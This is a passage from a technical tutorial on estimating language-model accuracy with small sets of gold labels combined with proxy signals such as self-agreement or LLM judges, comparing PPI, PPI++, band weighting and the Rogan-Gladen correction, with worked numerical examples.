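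For the low band, this gives 10 to 37 percent, while the usual formula gives 6 to 34 percent. The "exact" Clopper-Pearson interval gives about 8 to 39 percent. It covers the true value at least as often as its stated confidence level, but it is usually wider than necessary. A Bayesian interval with a uniform prior is another good option. If s of n answers are right, its limits are the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of a Beta(1 + s, 1 + n − s) distribution.

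In the same simulations, the usual interval for the paired difference, which compares two models on the same questions, was also too narrow in small samples. The interval from the bootstrap, which resamples the data, was too narrow as well. A Bayesian model of the paired results did better. These problems shrink as samples grow, and the simple formula is a reasonable approximation with 200 labels and 55 misjudged cases.

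### Cases that come in groups

The formulas so far assume that cases are independent, but they often aren't, for example when several questions concern the same patient. Suppose the 200 labels cover 50 patients with four questions each, and the paired differences for the same patient have a correlation of 0.3. The variance is then larger by a factor of 1 + (4 − 1) × 0.3 = 1.9, so the 200 labels give about the same precision as 105 independent ones. The half-width for Model A's bias grows from 0.073 to 0.10. Labelling one question for each of 200 patients would avoid this, but it may take longer because annotators have to read a new set of notes for each question.

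Statisticians usually handle grouped data with *clustered standard errors*, which add the observed correlation within each group to the variance. Bowyer and colleagues found that even these give intervals that are too narrow for small samples. Of the methods they tested, only a Bayesian model that gives each group its own accuracy had the right coverage at every sample size.

### Testing a ranking

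To check whether a proxy ranks models correctly, the evaluator grades all of them on the same gold sample and computes the Spearman correlation between proxy and gold scores. The number of models limits this test as much as the number of labels does. A random ordering matches the gold ranking one time in six with three models and one time in 24 with four, so a perfect match is significant at the 5 percent level only if there are at least four models.

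CancerGUIDE's correlation of 0.88 is based on eight model configurations. A common approximation gives a 95 percent interval of roughly 0.44 to 0.98. The approximation is crude for so few configurations, and it assumes they are independent draws from a larger group of models, which is doubtful because three of the eight are the same model at different settings.

That interval also leaves out the uncertainty in the gold scores. Models A and B differ by 1.5 points in true accuracy. With 200 shared cases and independent errors, the interval around their measured difference would have a half-width of about 9.5 points, so the gold sample often puts them in the wrong order. A proxy that ranked them correctly would then appear to be wrong. To measure this effect, the evaluator can resample the cases many times, rank the models again each time, and report how often each pair changes places. If the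 gold sample can't separate a pair, the evaluator can't use that pair to test the proxy.

### When the gold labels are wrong

A wrong gold label usually marks a right answer as wrong. It can also mark a wrong answer as right if the model and the annotator make the same mistake. If a share u of the model's right answers are marked wrong and a share v of its wrong answers are marked right, a model with true accuracy a has a measured accuracy of a(1 − u) + (1 − a)v. The measured bias shifts by the same amount in the opposite direction.

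Suppose 5 percent of the gold labels are wrong, the errors are independent of whether Model A is right, and the wrong labels never match Model A's wrong answers. Its measured accuracy falls from 0.635 to 0.635 × 0.95 = 0.603. The proxy score is 0.60, so the measured bias is −0.003, and the proxy appears almost unbiased when it actually understates accuracy by 3.5 points. A larger gold sample with the same rate of label errors would not correct this.

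Error rates of 5 percent or more are realistic. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked all 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions from many subjects. They accepted 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 (in some cases only the worked solution), and could not settle the other 689. Two teams of experts independently proposed the revisions, and another group made the final decisions. On the new version, the scores of seven models rose by about 8 to 12 points, but their order stayed the same except for one tie that the revision broke. The errors had therefore distorted the scores much more than the ranking. Reviewers also consulted models' answers during the revision, so some of the rise could come from corrections biased towards the answers models tend to give.

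Ye and colleagues estimate that at least 27 percent of the test labels in MedCalc-Bench are wrong or belong to questions without an answer. Compared with the new labels, the original labels understated the accuracy of four leading early-2026 models by 16 to 23 points. "At least" is a little strong, because the 27 percent consists mostly of labels that differ from Gemini's consensus, and the physicians sided with the original label on 10 of the 50 disputed cases they checked. However, the estimate counts none of the 160 deferred questions as errors, and those are probably the hardest to label.

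Other audits find fewer errors. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic language model, cites an estimate that errors in the answer key limit scores on the ArabicMMLU benchmark to about 96 percent, and an audit of fourteen Arabic benchmarks that removed at most 3.1 percent of the questions in any of them. Errors can also spread, since developers often build new benchmarks from old ones. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) traces some wrong labels to uncorrected mistakes in source datasets.

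Many of these figures come from cases selected because they looked suspicious. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 programming problems that the model o3 did not solve consistently. They found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4 percent). At least 16 percent of the benchmark's 500 problems are therefore flawed, but the 59.4 percent rate does not apply to the 362 problems outside the review. Epoch AI, a research organisation, had earlier estimated that 5 to 10 percent of the benchmark's problems were invalid. The two reviews may also have used different standards for what counts as a flaw.

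*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) reports an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks in which researchers flagged questions where at least half of the models agreed on an answer that differed from the key. Of the flagged questions they checked, about 24 percent had a wrong key, and in 65 percent the key was right and the models were wrong. The researchers did not apply the 24 percent to the full benchmarks because the flagged questions were not a random sample.

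A random comparison group solves this problem. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) audits a dataset in which people chose the better of two chatbot responses. A model that judged the labels found errors in 31.5 percent of the flagged examples and 18.4 percent of random ones. The rate among random examples estimates the error rate of the whole dataset, which the flagged examples alone would have overstated by 13 points. However, both figures depend heavily on the judge. Of the 191 errors that the first model confirmed, at least one of two other models agreed on 118, and both agreed on only 38.

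The evaluator can estimate the error rate of a gold sample by having a second annotator label a random part of it, which should include cases where the model and the first annotator agree. If the two annotators agree on 45 of 50 cases, their agreement rate is 90 percent, with a Wilson interval of 79 to 96 percent. If they make mistakes independently, at the same rate, and never make the same one, each is wrong about 5 percent of the time, because 0.95² is about 0.90. Two experts who trained at the same hospital or rely on the same outdated guideline may share mistakes, and then the true error rate is higher than this estimate. Choosing annotators from different institutions makes shared mistakes less likely.

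## Correcting the estimate with the gold sample

A biased proxy can still improve an accuracy estimate. The gold sample shows how the proxy's verdicts relate to correctness, and the unlabelled cases show how often each verdict occurs. Combining the two can give a more precise estimate than the gold labels alone, but some common ways of combining them give a less precise one.

Suppose an evaluator has gold labels for Model A's answers to 200 random cases, and 2,000 separate cases from the same population without gold labels. As before, the proxy passes an answer only if its agreement rate is in the high band. In the typical gold sample, it passes 96 right answers and 24 wrong ones, and fails 31 right and 49 wrong. It passes the answers to 1,200 of the 2,000 unlabelled cases.

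### Using agreement in place of a judge

Most of the recent methods come from work on language models that act as judges, where people check a small sample of the verdicts. The formulas need only a yes/no verdict on each case, so "retained" and "not retained" can replace a judge's "correct" and "incorrect".

A judge is a separate system, so its error rates may stay similar when it marks a new model. The retained flag comes from the evaluated model's own samples, so its error rates depend on that model, the temperature, the number of samples and the threshold. The flag passes 76 percent of right answers and 33 percent of wrong ones for Model A, and 88 and 67 percent for Model B. Each model therefore needs its own correction, and the evaluator has to sample the gold cases exactly as it samples the unlabelled ones.

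If the key comes from other models, an answer passes when it matches the key. Cases without a key need a verdict too, because dropping them would bring back the selection bias. The evaluator can mark them all as failures or put them in a third category.

### The difference estimator

The simplest estimate uses only the gold sample, not the proxy. For Model A, this *gold-only* estimate is 0.635, with a standard error of 0.034. The only assumption is that the gold sample is a random draw from the target population.

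The *difference estimator* starts from the proxy score on the unlabelled cases and subtracts the bias measured in the gold sample. Write Y for the accuracy in the gold sample, G for the proxy score in the gold sample, and U for the proxy score on the unlabelled cases. The estimate is

U − (G − Y) = 0.60 − (0.60 − 0.635) = 0.635

Hofer, Maynez and colleagues (2024) note in *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* that statisticians knew this formula long before machine-learning researchers adopted it under the name prediction-powered inference (PPI). The formula assumes that the proxy's average bias is the same in both sets of cases, which random sampling guarantees on average.

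Its variance is that of the measured bias, 0.274 per gold label as in the previous section, plus a part for the unlabelled cases. With N unlabelled cases, n gold labels and a proxy score p, it is

p(1 − p)/N + 0.274/n = 0.24/2,000 + 0.274/200

The standard error is 0.039, worse than the 0.034 from the gold labels alone.

For example, suppose the gold sample contains 130 high-band cases instead of the expected 120. About one sample in twelve has 130 or more. Model A is right on 104 of the 130 high-band cases, 22 of the 44 middle-band cases and 5 of the 26 low-band cases. Its gold accuracy is 131/200 = 0.655, which is 2 points too high because the sample has too many easy cases. The proxy score is 0.65 in this sample and 0.60 on the unlabelled cases, so the difference estimator lowers the estimate by the full 5 points, to 0.605. The correction is in the right direction but more than twice as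 large as it should be.

### Tuning the weight

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve this problem by applying only part of the correction:

Y + λ(U − G)

A weight λ of 0 gives the gold-only estimate, and a weight of 1 gives the difference estimator. On average, U and G are equal, so any fixed weight leaves the estimate unbiased. The evaluator can therefore choose the weight that makes the variance smallest:

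1. The variance is Var(gold)/n − 2λ × Cov/n + λ² × Var(proxy) × (1/n + 1/N), where Cov is the covariance between the gold and proxy verdicts.
2. Setting the derivative with respect to λ to zero gives λ = Cov / ((1 + n/N) × Var(proxy)).
3. For the retained flag, Cov/Var(proxy) equals r − x, the accuracy on retained cases minus the accuracy on the rest. For Model A, this is 0.80 − 0.3875 = 0.4125.
4. The weight is therefore 0.4125/1.1 = 0.375.

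Dividing by 1.1 accounts for the fact that the proxy score on 2,000 cases is also uncertain. With this weight, the standard error is 0.031. In the unlucky sample, the estimate becomes 0.655 − 0.375 × 0.05 = 0.636, almost exactly the true accuracy.

The tuned weight also protects against a poor proxy. If the model is no more accurate on retained cases than on the rest, r − x is zero, and so is the weight. The estimator then ignores the proxy. In the table, Model A keeps its overall accuracy of 0.635 and its retained share of 0.60, but the gap between retained cases and the rest changes:

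| Gap in accuracy | Tuned weight | Gold-only error | Difference estimator error | PPI++ error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.034 | 0.050 | 0.034 |
| 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.034 | 0.045 | 0.033 |
| 0.41 | 0.375 | 0.034 | 0.039 | 0.031 |
| 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.034 | 0.032 | 0.028 |
| 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.034 | 0.024 | 0.021 |

The difference estimator beats the gold-only mean only if the gap is larger than (1 + n/N)/2, which is 0.55 here.

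In practice, the evaluator estimates the weight from the same gold labels. With 200 labels, the estimate would typically be off by about 0.06, which raises the variance by only half a percent. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the tuned estimator is at least as precise as the gold-only one in large samples. In their simulations with 10,000 unlabelled cases, the tuned estimator behaved like the difference estimator when the predictions had little noise and like the gold-only mean when they had a lot. It clearly beat both when the noise was moderate.

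The weight does not depend on the size of the proxy's bias. Model B's proxy score is 18 points too high, but the correction removes that error. The proxy improves Model B's estimate very little because the accuracy gap is only 0.30. Tuning lowers the standard error from 0.034 to 0.033.

A proxy with more bias can even be the better choice. Suppose the evaluator replaces Model A's yes/no flag with the agreement rate, and every case has its band's average rate of 0.95, 0.70 or 0.40. The average rate is 0.805, so this proxy overstates accuracy by 17 points, while the flag understates it by 3.5 points. Yet the plain difference estimator now has a standard error of 0.031, as good as that of the tuned estimator with the flag. The agreement rate is too high by similar amounts in all three bands (15, 20 and 20 points), so the evaluator can measure its bias precisely with the gold sample. The flag's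 bias is harder to measure because the flag is wrong in opposite directions on different cases.

### Weighting accuracy by band

The evaluator can also average the bands' gold accuracies, weighting each by the band's share of all cases, as with the previous section's stratified sample. This also works with a simple random sample if the evaluator sorts the labelled cases into bands afterwards. The typical sample again gives 0.635. The evaluator needs to fix the bands before anyone sees the gold labels, and each band needs enough labels for a usable average. The method assumes that accuracy within each band is the same for labelled and unlabelled cases.

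The variance has two parts. Differences between right and wrong answers within the bands contribute 0.1825 per case, which only the 200 gold labels reduce. Differences between the bands' accuracies contribute 0.0493 per case, while all 2,200 cases reduce this part because the evaluator knows every case's band. The standard error is √(0.1825/200 + 0.0493/2,200) = 0.031. In the unlucky sample, the estimate is 0.636 because the method no longer overweights the extra high-band cases.

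Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, without further assumptions, averaging the gold verdicts for each proxy verdict is the most precise method in large samples. PPI++ matches this precision when the proxy is yes/no. For Model A, weighting two groups, retained and not retained, gives the same standard error as PPI++ to at least four decimal places. Using all three bands lowers the standard error from 0.0312 to 0.0306.

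More categories help most when accuracy doesn't rise in a straight line with the proxy. Chen and colleagues simulated a proxy with three values and made its relation to the true outcome less and less linear. All the corrected intervals had about the right coverage. Learning a separate average for each value or fitting a flexible curve gave the narrowest intervals, and the plain difference estimator gave the widest.

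Fisch and colleagues combine bands with tuning by giving each band its own weight λ. They made ten bands from the automatic rater's scores. One of their datasets, Seahorse, contains 2,727 machine-written summaries that people had checked for claims the source document did not support. On Seahorse, PPI++ made the intervals up to about 10 percent narrower than human labels alone did, and the banded version made them up to about 20 percent narrower. With the best allocation they tried, 300 human ratings combined with the automatic rater gave roughly the same precision as 600 human ratings alone. Separate weights would add nothing for Model A's flag, since the flag is the same for every case in a band, but they could help if the evaluator used each case's exact agreement rate.

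Hofer and colleagues reach similar estimates by simulation. For a judge with a few possible verdicts, they use what they call a *chain rule estimate*, which combines the probability of each verdict with the probability that a human approves the answer given that verdict. Applied to Model A's bands, the procedure is:

1. For a band with s right answers out of n, draw a plausible accuracy from a Beta(s + ½, n − s + ½) distribution. For the high band, this is Beta(96.5, 24.5).
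2. Draw plausible band shares in a similar way from the unlabelled cases.
3. Multiply each accuracy by its share and add the results.
4. Repeat 10,000 times, and take the range that contains the middle 95 percent of the totals.

For Model A, this range is about 0.58 to 0.69. The method is convenient because an evaluator can change the formula in step 3 without deriving a new variance. For the plain difference estimator, Hofer and colleagues found that the Bayesian and classical intervals were nearly identical.

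### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Epidemiologists have a different correction for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in 1978. It uses the test's sensitivity and specificity, which for the retained flag are:

- sensitivity = share of right answers that the proxy passes = 96/127 = 0.756
- specificity = share of wrong answers that the proxy fails = 49/73 = 0.671

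If the true accuracy is a, the proxy passes a share U = a × sensitivity + (1 − a) × (1 − specificity) of all answers. Solving for a gives

a = (U + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For Model A, this is (0.60 + 0.671 − 1)/(0.756 + 0.671 − 1) = 0.271/0.427 = 0.635.

The denominator is Youden's J. A perfect proxy has a J of 1, and a proxy that passes right and wrong answers equally often has a J of 0. Dividing by J magnifies sampling errors. For Model A, a 1-point error in U moves the estimate by 1/0.427, or 2.3 points. Errors in the measured sensitivity and specificity add further uncertainty to the estimate.

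Lee, Zeng and colleagues derive the variance in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026). With n₁ right and n₀ wrong answers in the gold sample, and with se and sp for sensitivity and specificity, it is

[U(1 − U)/N + a² × se(1 − se)/n₁ + (1 − a)² × sp(1 − sp)/n₀] / J²

For Model A, the standard error is 0.078, more than twice that of the gold labels alone. In the unlucky sample, the correction gives 0.535, which is 10 points too low, although the gold accuracy in that sample was only 2 points too high.

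Lee and colleagues recommend an interval that adds a few artificial successes and failures to each count to improve its performance in small samples. For Model A, the interval is valid but very wide, running from 0.48 to 0.79. Coverage stayed close to 95 percent in 10,000 simulations at each of 21 true accuracies, with 1,000 test cases, 200 labels, a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. On Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two chatbots gave the better response, the 95 percent intervals for six models covered the true win rate 95 to 99 percent of the time.

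They also derive how many right and wrong answers a gold sample should contain to make the interval shortest. An evaluator who uses agreement can rarely apply this rule, because nobody knows which answers are right before labelling them. The rule would barely shorten Model A's interval anyway, since the 127 right and 73 wrong answers in its random sample are already close to the best split.

The variance formula implies that, with unlimited unlabelled cases, the corrected estimate is more precise than the gold-only mean only if the squared correlation between the proxy and gold verdicts is at least one half. Model A's squared correlation is 0.18, which is below that threshold. If sensitivity and specificity are equal and the true accuracy is 50 percent, the condition requires a J of at least 0.71. None of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tested on Chatbot Arena met their version of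 the condition, so human votes alone would have been more precise. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

James Fiedler recommends reporting J with a confidence interval before trusting any corrected score. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), he had two judges mark two models' answers to mathematics and biology questions. J ranged from 0.09 to 0.67, depending on the judge, the subject and the model being marked. For the model with the lowest J in biology, the Rogan-Gladen intervals covered most of the range from 0 to 1. PPI++ was much more stable. When there are many unlabelled cases, its weight is approximately a(1 − a)J/(p(1 − p)), which shrinks as J falls, while the Rogan-Gladen multiplier, 1/J, grows.

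### What has to stay constant

Lee and colleagues prefer the Rogan-Gladen correction despite its variance because it remains valid when accuracy differs between the labelled and unlabelled cases, as long as sensitivity and specificity are the same in both. Suppose Model A's accuracy on a new set of cases is 0.50 and the flag still passes 75.6 percent of right answers and 32.9 percent of wrong ones. The proxy score is then 0.542. The Rogan-Gladen formula recovers the true 0.50. The difference estimator adds the old bias correction of 3.5 points and gives 0.577. Weighting the old accuracies for retained and other cases gives 0.61, and the old gold-only estimate remains 0.635.

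This is plausible for a judge that marks easy and hard questions equally well, but less plausible for agreement. When cases get harder, a model may give even its right answers less consistently, which lowers sensitivity. The flag's error rates also differ between models, and using Model A's rates for Model B would give an estimated accuracy of 110 percent.

With a random gold sample from the same population as the unlabelled cases, all these assumptions hold and precision decides between the methods:

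| Method | Standard error | Estimate from the unlucky sample | What must match between labelled and unlabelled cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold-only mean | 0.034 | 0.655 | accuracy |
| Difference estimator (PPI) | 0.039 | 0.605 | average bias of the proxy |
| PPI++ | 0.031 | 0.636 | the population they come from |
| Band weighting | 0.031 | 0.636 | accuracy within each band |
| Rogan-Gladen | 0.078 | 0.535 | sensitivity and specificity |

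### Simulations and real comparisons

Chen and colleagues prove that in large samples the difference estimator is always more precise than Rogan-Gladen for any imperfect yes/no proxy that does better than chance. They simulated sets of 2,000 cases with 20, 100 or 200 gold labels, varying the true accuracy from 10 to 90 percent and the proxy's sensitivity and specificity from 0.6 to 0.8. PPI++ and the method that averages the gold verdicts for each proxy verdict gave nearly identical intervals, typically 35 to 55 percent narrower than those of the difference estimator. The Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those of PPI++ when sensitivity and specificity were both 0.6. The Rogan-Gladen estimates were also noticeably biased when there were only 20 labels.

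They then used votes from Chatbot Arena for three pairs of models, with 414 to 494 comparisons per pair. Two judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2, predicted the human votes, and the researchers used a random tenth of the votes as gold labels. Over 1,000 random splits, the 90 percent intervals had these average widths:

| Method | Average width of the interval |
|---|---|
| PPI++, averaging by verdict, maximum likelihood | 0.27 to 0.30 |
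| Difference estimator | 0.35 to 0.44 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 0.76 to 0.96 |

The intervals from the uncorrected judge scores were narrow, but in three of the six combinations of judge and model pair they never contained the true win rate.

The comparison leaves out the gold-only mean. With 41 to 49 votes and win rates near one half, the usual 90 percent interval for that mean would be only about 0.24 to 0.26 wide. The results are good evidence that PPI++ is better than the other corrections, but they do not show that using a judge was better than using the human votes alone.

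### Testing against a required accuracy

Sometimes the evaluator only needs to know whether a model meets a requirement. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test that uses a judge's verdicts but limits the chance of approving a model whose error rate is too high. Suppose a company will release Model A only if its error rate is below 45 percent, and accepts a 5 percent risk of a false approval.

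1. The flag fails 67.1 percent of wrong answers and 24.4 percent of right ones. If the error rate were exactly 45 percent, it would fail 0.45 × 0.671 + 0.55 × 0.244 = 43.6 percent of all answers.
2. This figure has a standard error of 3.4 points, mostly because the evaluator measured the two rates on only 200 cases. The test lowers the cutoff by 1.645 standard errors, to 38.0 percent.
3. The flag fails 40 percent of the unlabelled answers. That is above the cutoff, so the company cannot approve the model.

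With the 200 gold labels alone, the cutoff for the measured error rate would be 39.2 percent. Model A's measured error rate is 36.5 percent, so the model would pass. Using the proxy this way made the test less likely to pass an acceptable model.

Feng and colleagues derive the condition under which their test has more power than one based on human labels alone. Again, the judge must have high sensitivity and specificity. They tested the method on simulated data, two collections of toxic or hateful comments, and a dataset of unsafe chatbot responses. PPI usually had more power than their test, especially with poor judges. They accept the lower power because their test shows which of the judge's error rates is causing the problem. They describe the limit on false approvals as a finite-sample guarantee, but their theorem includes an error term that disappears only as the samples grow, so the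 5 percent limit is approximate when the gold sample is small.

They also compare their test with an ideal version that uses the judge's exact error rates. This ideal version had more power than any practical method they tried, including PPI. For Model A, knowing the flag's exact sensitivity and specificity would give a standard error of 0.020, compared with 0.031 for PPI++. The evaluator has to estimate those rates from 200 labels, which removes most of the benefit of the 2,000 unlabelled cases.

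### Limiting the error rates

Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) try to recover some of that benefit in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*. Their method estimates the model's error rate and the judge's two error rates together by *maximum likelihood*, which means choosing the values that make the observed labels and verdicts most probable. Without further restrictions, this is as precise as PPI++ in large samples. They also require the judge's rates to lie within 75 percent credible intervals calculated from the gold sample. For Model A, these intervals would be about 0.71 to 0.80 for sensitivity and about 0.60 to 0.73 for specificity.

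With a typical gold sample, the unrestricted estimates already lie within these limits, so the limits have no effect. When the gold sample and the unlabelled cases imply different rates, the limits keep the estimate from moving too far, but they introduce some bias if the true rates lie outside them.

The researchers tested the method on a classifier of toxic comments and on a chatbot's unsafe responses. It reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9 percent compared with PPI++ and similar methods, with the largest gains when labels were scarce. A 9 percent reduction in squared error makes the typical error about 5 percent smaller, since √0.91 is about 0.95. A version that divides cases into bands by the judge's confidence reduced the squared error by up to about 23 percent on the comments and just over 30 percent on the chatbot responses.

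These gains are useful, but the theory behind them is incomplete. Shen and colleagues analyse the case where the judge's rates are fixed at single values, but their method limits the rates to intervals, which it calculates from the same labels it then uses in the estimate. They show that fixing a rate at the wrong value causes a bias that more data does not remove. With a small gold sample, an evaluator may accept a little bias in return for less variance. If the result has to support a strict confidence statement, PPI++ or band weighting is easier to defend.

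### Recalibrating the agreement rate

These methods all estimate an average, not the probability that a single answer is right. The agreement rate can't be used directly as that probability either. Model A's high-band answers, for example, have an average agreement rate of 0.95 but are right only 80 percent of the time.

*Recalibration* uses the gold sample to convert one number into the other. The simplest way is to replace each agreement rate with the measured accuracy of its band, so that a high-band answer gets 80 percent, a middle-band answer 50 percent and a low-band answer 20 percent. Averaging these values over all cases gives the band-weighted estimate of accuracy. The alternative is to fit a smooth curve, for example with logistic regression. For an agreement rate q, the curve

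1 / (1 + exp(3.45 − 5q))

gives 79 percent at q = 0.95, 51 percent at 0.70 and 19 percent at 0.40. It also gives a value between the bands, such as 69 percent at 0.85.

Recalibration needs more labels than estimating a single average because each probability has to be right separately. In the overall average, an overestimate in one band can offset an underestimate in another. With 200 random labels, the low band has only about 30, so the standard error of its accuracy is 7 points, compared with 3 points for the band-weighted average.

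To measure accuracy to within ±5 points in every band, the evaluator needs about 246 labels in the high band, 384 in the middle band and 246 in the low band, or 876 in total. This assumes the evaluator can choose how many cases to label from each band. In a simple random sample, only 15 percent of the labels would fall in the low band, so the evaluator would need about 1,640 labels to get 246 there. To measure only the overall accuracy with the same precision, the evaluator needs about 360 random labels. With ten narrower bands, the evaluator would need up to 3,840 labels.

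A logistic curve needs fewer labels than separate bands because it has only two parameters and uses every label to estimate both. However, the evaluator has to assume that the relationship between agreement and accuracy follows the curve's shape. If accuracy rises with agreement up to 0.9 and then falls because the model consistently repeats a common misconception, the curve will give those answers too high a probability of being correct. Separate bands would reveal the problem if the highest band had enough labels.

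Fisch et al. and Hofer et al. both point out that recalibration and PPI have different aims, although PPI can use recalibrated scores as a better proxy. They suggest setting aside some of the gold labels for recalibration. This matters most for a flexible curve, which can fit chance patterns in its training labels and then appear less biased on them than on new cases.

Recalibration cannot separate right answers from wrong ones that have the same agreement rate. All 1,200 of Model A's high-band answers get an 80 percent probability of being right, including the 240 that are wrong. Recalibration also keeps the bands in the same order, so the AUROC calculated from them stays at 0.74. To judge single answers more accurately, the evaluator needs another signal, such as agreement with other models.

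## How much the correction saves, and when it fails

With 200 gold labels and 2,000 unlabelled cases, PPI++ lowered the standard error of the estimate of Model A's accuracy from 0.034 to 0.031. Collecting about 40 more gold labels would have had the same effect.

### The saving in labels

Write ρ for the correlation between the proxy's verdict and the gold verdict, and suppose that there are unlimited unlabelled cases.

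1. With n gold labels, the gold-only estimate has a variance of Var(gold)/n.
2. With the best weight, PPI++ removes Cov²/(n × Var(proxy)) from this variance.
3. Since ρ² = Cov²/(Var(gold) × Var(proxy)), the remaining variance is (1 − ρ²) × Var(gold)/n.
4. For the same precision, PPI++ therefore needs only 1 − ρ² times as many labels.

Model A has a correlation of 0.42, so 200 labels with the proxy give an estimate as precise as 200/(1 − 0.42²), or about 240, labels without it. At CancerGUIDE's price of nearly $390 a label, this saves about $16,000, minus the cost of sampling the unlabelled cases. Using all three agreement bands makes the 200 labels equivalent to about 254. For Model B they are equivalent to only 213, and for the four setups in Ding's GPQA data, to between about 204 and 223.

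| Correlation with the gold verdict | Labels saved | 200 labels are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4% | 208 |
| 0.42 (Model A) | 18% | 243 |
| 0.6 | 36% | 313 |
| 0.71 | 50% | about 400 |
| 0.9 | 81% | 1,053 |

The saving depends on the squared correlation, so a moderately good proxy saves little. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, considers a proxy worthwhile if the squared correlation is at least 0.4 and too poor to use if it is below 0.2. The squared correlation for Model A's retained flag is just below 0.2.

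A proxy can also be right on most cases and still save no human labels. Suppose a model is right 90 percent of the time, and a proxy passes 90 percent of the model's answers at random. The proxy's verdict is right on 82 percent of cases and its score has no bias, but its correlation with the gold verdict is zero.

*Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) reports larger savings for a model used as a judge. With 100 labels from R-Judge, a safety dataset, the corrected 90 percent intervals were 16 to 20 percent narrower than intervals from the labels alone, and they contained the true value about as often as they should. The width of an interval shrinks with √(1 − ρ²), so matching the corrected intervals without the model would take about 142 to 156 labels.

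### Why the saving rarely exceeds one half

A better formula would not help much. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) proves that no unbiased estimator that uses only yes/no verdicts on randomly drawn cases can have a lower variance than PPI++ with the best weight.

The saving also has a proven limit. If the proxy's verdicts are right at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model's answers, ρ² is at most one half, so the proxy can save at most half of the labels, however many unlabelled cases there are. This matters most for new models, which are often better than the models available to judge them.

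The proof looks for the largest possible ρ²:

1. Fix the model's accuracy and the share of verdicts that are right, and let the proxy's specificity vary. The derivative of ρ² is zero at two values. At one of them ρ² is zero, and the other is not a possible specificity. The maximum must therefore be at a specificity of 0 or 1.
2. With a specificity of 0, the proxy passes every wrong answer. Maximizing over the remaining quantities gives a ρ² of at most 1/9.
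3. With a specificity of 1, the proxy fails every wrong answer, and its only mistakes are right answers that it also fails. In this case, ρ² equals the sensitivity times the share of failed answers that are wrong. The proxy makes at least as many mistakes as the model, so at most half of the answers it fails are wrong, and ρ² is at most ½.

Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 cases right, and a proxy passes 80 of the right answers and fails the other 10 along with all 10 wrong ones. The proxy's verdicts and the model's answers are then both right 90 percent of the time. Here ρ² is the proxy's sensitivity (80/90) times the share of failed answers that are wrong (10/20), which is 0.44, so 200 labels with the correction give as precise an estimate as 360 labels alone.

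The limit in step 2 applies when a weaker model supplies the key for yes/no questions and the evaluated model is right on every question the weaker model gets right. Whenever the evaluated model is wrong, the key contains the same wrong answer, so the proxy's specificity is 0. Dorner and colleagues show that 200 human labels combined with the proxy then give an estimate at most as precise as 225 human labels would give alone.

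They then measured the correlation on three benchmarks, using models that have since been superseded. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the correction saved more than half of the labels only when the leading models of 2024 judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. It often saved far less than half, even when a stronger model judged a slightly weaker one. On MT-Bench, where experts choose the better of two chatbot responses, using GPT-4's verdicts saved almost half of the labels for some models, but always less than half. On TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, no combination of models saved half.

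Replacing the yes/no verdict with the probability the judge assigned to the model's answer helped in every MMLU comparison. With Llama 3.1 405B as the judge, the saving slightly exceeded one half for Llama 3 70B, but not for stronger models. Looking at each MMLU subject separately made little difference. When Claude judged the weaker GPT-4, the saving exceeded one half in only six of the 57 subjects.

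### When the proxy is the model's own consistency

The limit applies in fewer cases when the evaluator scores a model against the model's own majority answers. Without a threshold, the proxy marks every answer correct, so its verdict is right as often as the model is. The theorem still applies, but the correction saves nothing because a verdict that never varies can't correlate with the human labels.

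With a threshold, the verdict is right when the model is right on a retained case or wrong on a dropped one. If the model is wrong on more than half of the dropped cases, the verdicts are therefore right more often than the answers, and the theorem no longer applies. Model A is wrong on 61 percent of its dropped cases, so the flag's verdicts are right more often than the model's answers (72.5 percent versus 63.5 percent). The models in Ding's GPQA data and in Tong and Gong's results were also wrong on most of the dropped questions.

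Dorner and colleagues give a weaker limit for such cases. If the proxy makes ε times as many mistakes as the model, with ε at most 1, each label used with the proxy is worth at most 2/ε labels used alone. For Model A, ε is 0.275/0.365, or about 0.75, so 200 labels are worth at most about 530, though their actual worth is about 240.

Using consistency saves more labels when nearly all inconsistent answers are wrong. Based on Tong and Gong's figures for gpt-4.1-mini, 200 labels combined with consistency would give an estimate as precise as about 230 labels alone on GPQA, 370 on MATH-500 and more than 700 on AIME 2024. The AIME figure comes from only 30 questions and could easily be far off, but it suggests that a model's own consistency can save more than half of the labels.

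### Very small gold samples

Angelopoulos and colleagues write that PPI++ intervals "always improve on classical intervals". This is true for large samples. With few labels, the estimated weight may be so inaccurate that the correction adds more error than it removes.

In *No Free Lunch*, Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) worked out when this happens. PPI++ gains from the covariance between the proxy and gold verdicts, but the evaluator has to estimate that covariance from the gold sample. If the typical error in the covariance estimate is larger than the covariance, using the proxy makes the accuracy estimate worse. For normally distributed data and unlimited unlabelled cases, PPI++ beats the gold-only mean only if the correlation is above 1/√(n − 2).

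Yes/no verdicts are not normally distributed, but the formula gives a rough idea of how many labels PPI++ needs to break even:

| Model | Squared correlation | Labels to break even | With cross-fitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.18 | 8 | 16 |
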